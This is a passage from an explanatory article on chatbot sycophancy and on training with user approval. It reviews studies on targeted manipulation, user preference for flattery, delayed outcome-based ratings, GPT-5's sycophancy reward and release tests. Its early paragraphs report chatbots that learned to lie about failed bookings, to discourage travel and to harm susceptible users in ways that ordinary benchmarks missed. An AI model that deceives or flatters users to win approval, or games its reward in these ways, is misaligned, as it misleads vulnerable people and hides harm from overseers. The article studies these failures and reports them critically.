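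Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that got through.

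Ordinary tests would have missed much of this. Training often did not change the chatbot's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

The simulation can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how reliably a chatbot could identify them. The researchers' prompts made the susceptible users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held when the descriptions did not say so outright. Williams and colleagues also call the advice setting unrealistic. Because of the cost and ethical problems, they did not test real users. The largest model they trained had 27 billion parameters. A company would also normally combine user ratings with other rewards. The experiment is good evidence that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how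 often this happens in commercial chatbots.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Several experiments have tested the assumption behind these worries, that people like sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

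The team also assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people, but this kind of harm would not show up in ratings of the chatbot.

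Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for concern. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger, and first asked which way each person was leaning. Their chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who began with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. If the chatbot had pushed people further the way they were leaning, their choices should have been further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

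When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot still more sycophantic, people rated it less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, because people may like some affirmation but be put off by more. If so, training on approval would stop at the level people like best, which may still be higher than is good for them. The subject of the conversation also matters, since someone dividing an imaginary investment needs less sympathy than someone describing a quarrel with their sister.

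The evidence on how sycophantic chatbots affect quarrels is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who talked to an AI prompted to be the opposite. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the conflict or the other AI made them more willing. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict and found no increase in blaming the other person.

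Users can also fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with help from either a more sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot, and most did not recognise how sycophancy affected the responses. One participant blamed their own questions when the more sycophantic chatbot failed to suggest alternatives. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had rejected their mistaken theory. In a live product, that low rating would have counted against a useful correction. However, participants felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so asking what they had learned might have produced better feedback than asking how reliable the chatbot was.

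### Asking again after the consequences

One remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen the results of a response. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot by training two versions of Llama 3 8B. The first learned from judgements made at the end of each conversation. The second learned from judgements made after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase, such as the buyer discovering that a television lacked the promised resolution. The same language model, rather than real users, made the judgements for both versions. In the second version, a false promise was no longer rewarded, because it didn't change what the customer received.

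The team then tested the two chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. After that, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The last row gives a score for the purchase, which is −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product.

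| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But the experiment was a favourable case for delayed ratings, because each shopper had one clear requirement and learned within minutes whether it had been met. The consequences of advice to leave a partner or change careers are much harder to simulate.

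Liang and colleagues note that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. A developer could instead ask real users about the consequences a month later, but outcomes depend on luck as well as advice. If good career advice works out 60% of the time and bad advice 40%, the developer would need about 95 outcomes for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users may also never discover the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had validated still held those beliefs, so they would probably have given a positive rating later too.

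OpenAI promised to emphasise long-term satisfaction, which is a broader measure, but its usefulness depends largely on how a company defines it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in A/B tests partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. A company that treated returning users as satisfied users would have released the same update with more confidence. Asking users directly about the chatbot can also fail, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful throughout the three weeks.

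Questions about the rest of a person's life are more informative. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a company would need randomised groups to find out whether its chatbot caused these outcomes.

### Separate rewards and tests that can stop a release

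Another approach is to combine the reward for approval with rewards for accuracy, safety or candour. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes grading responses for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

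These are large improvements, and the second result comes from live conversations. But the scores depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. If the grading used in testing misses the same kinds of flattery as the grading used in training, the chatbot can score well and keep flattering people in those ways. An accuracy reward has a narrower use, because some questions, such as whether someone was right to be angry with a friend, have no answer that can be looked up. The GPT-4o update also showed that a protective reward works only while its weight is large enough, so developers have to recheck the weights whenever they add a signal.

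Release tests are a second safeguard. They could have stopped the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious to OpenAI's testers and, within days, to its users. They are less suited to catching targeted manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A tester would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that occurs in one in 1,000. Developers can instead write test conversations in which the user seems isolated, dependent or delusional. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test set for emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

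A test can block a release only if the company is willing to act on the result. OpenAI's testers objected to the GPT-4o update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company gave more weight to performance metrics. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In such a company, there will be constant pressure to relax a release test that lowers engagement, which is a reason to set the passing score before anyone sees the A/B results.

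### What users know about their own needs

Companies still have reason to listen to their users. Users got the GPT-4o update withdrawn by complaining publicly as soon as it came out. Although their ratings had favoured the flattering version on average, their written complaints described exactly what was wrong with it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' corrections helped models fix errors that a strong AI judge often missed.

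Experts can be wrong about what harms people. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their results, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people's choices further apart, but it brought them closer together. A company that relied on such predictions might have removed advice that was helping people decide. There is also a moral objection to overruling users. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them even when the aim is to help.

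Users of GPT-4o made a similar case when OpenAI replaced it. The company brought the model back after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move creative work to another model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and that some felt its successors lacked its understanding. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people likewise described ChatGPT's affirmation as support they could easily get. Attachment doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for someone, but removing it hurts people who may have little other support.

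A company can give users' judgement the most weight where users can check the result themselves. A programmer knows whether the code ran, and anyone can tell whether a reply was too long or its tone grated. OpenAI credits user feedback for improvements to tone and conversational flow in GPT-5.3 Instant, and notes that benchmarks don't always reveal problems in these areas. A user's approval is much weaker evidence that a chatbot is right about a diagnosis, a legal claim or the character of a spouse who isn't in the conversation.

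Letting people choose a chatbot's personality in advance, as ChatGPT now does, respects their judgement without training everyone's model on it. Someone who selects "candid" while calm may be glad of it later, at a moment when they would have given flattery a thumbs-up. But most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, so many people would probably use such a setting to get more affirmation.
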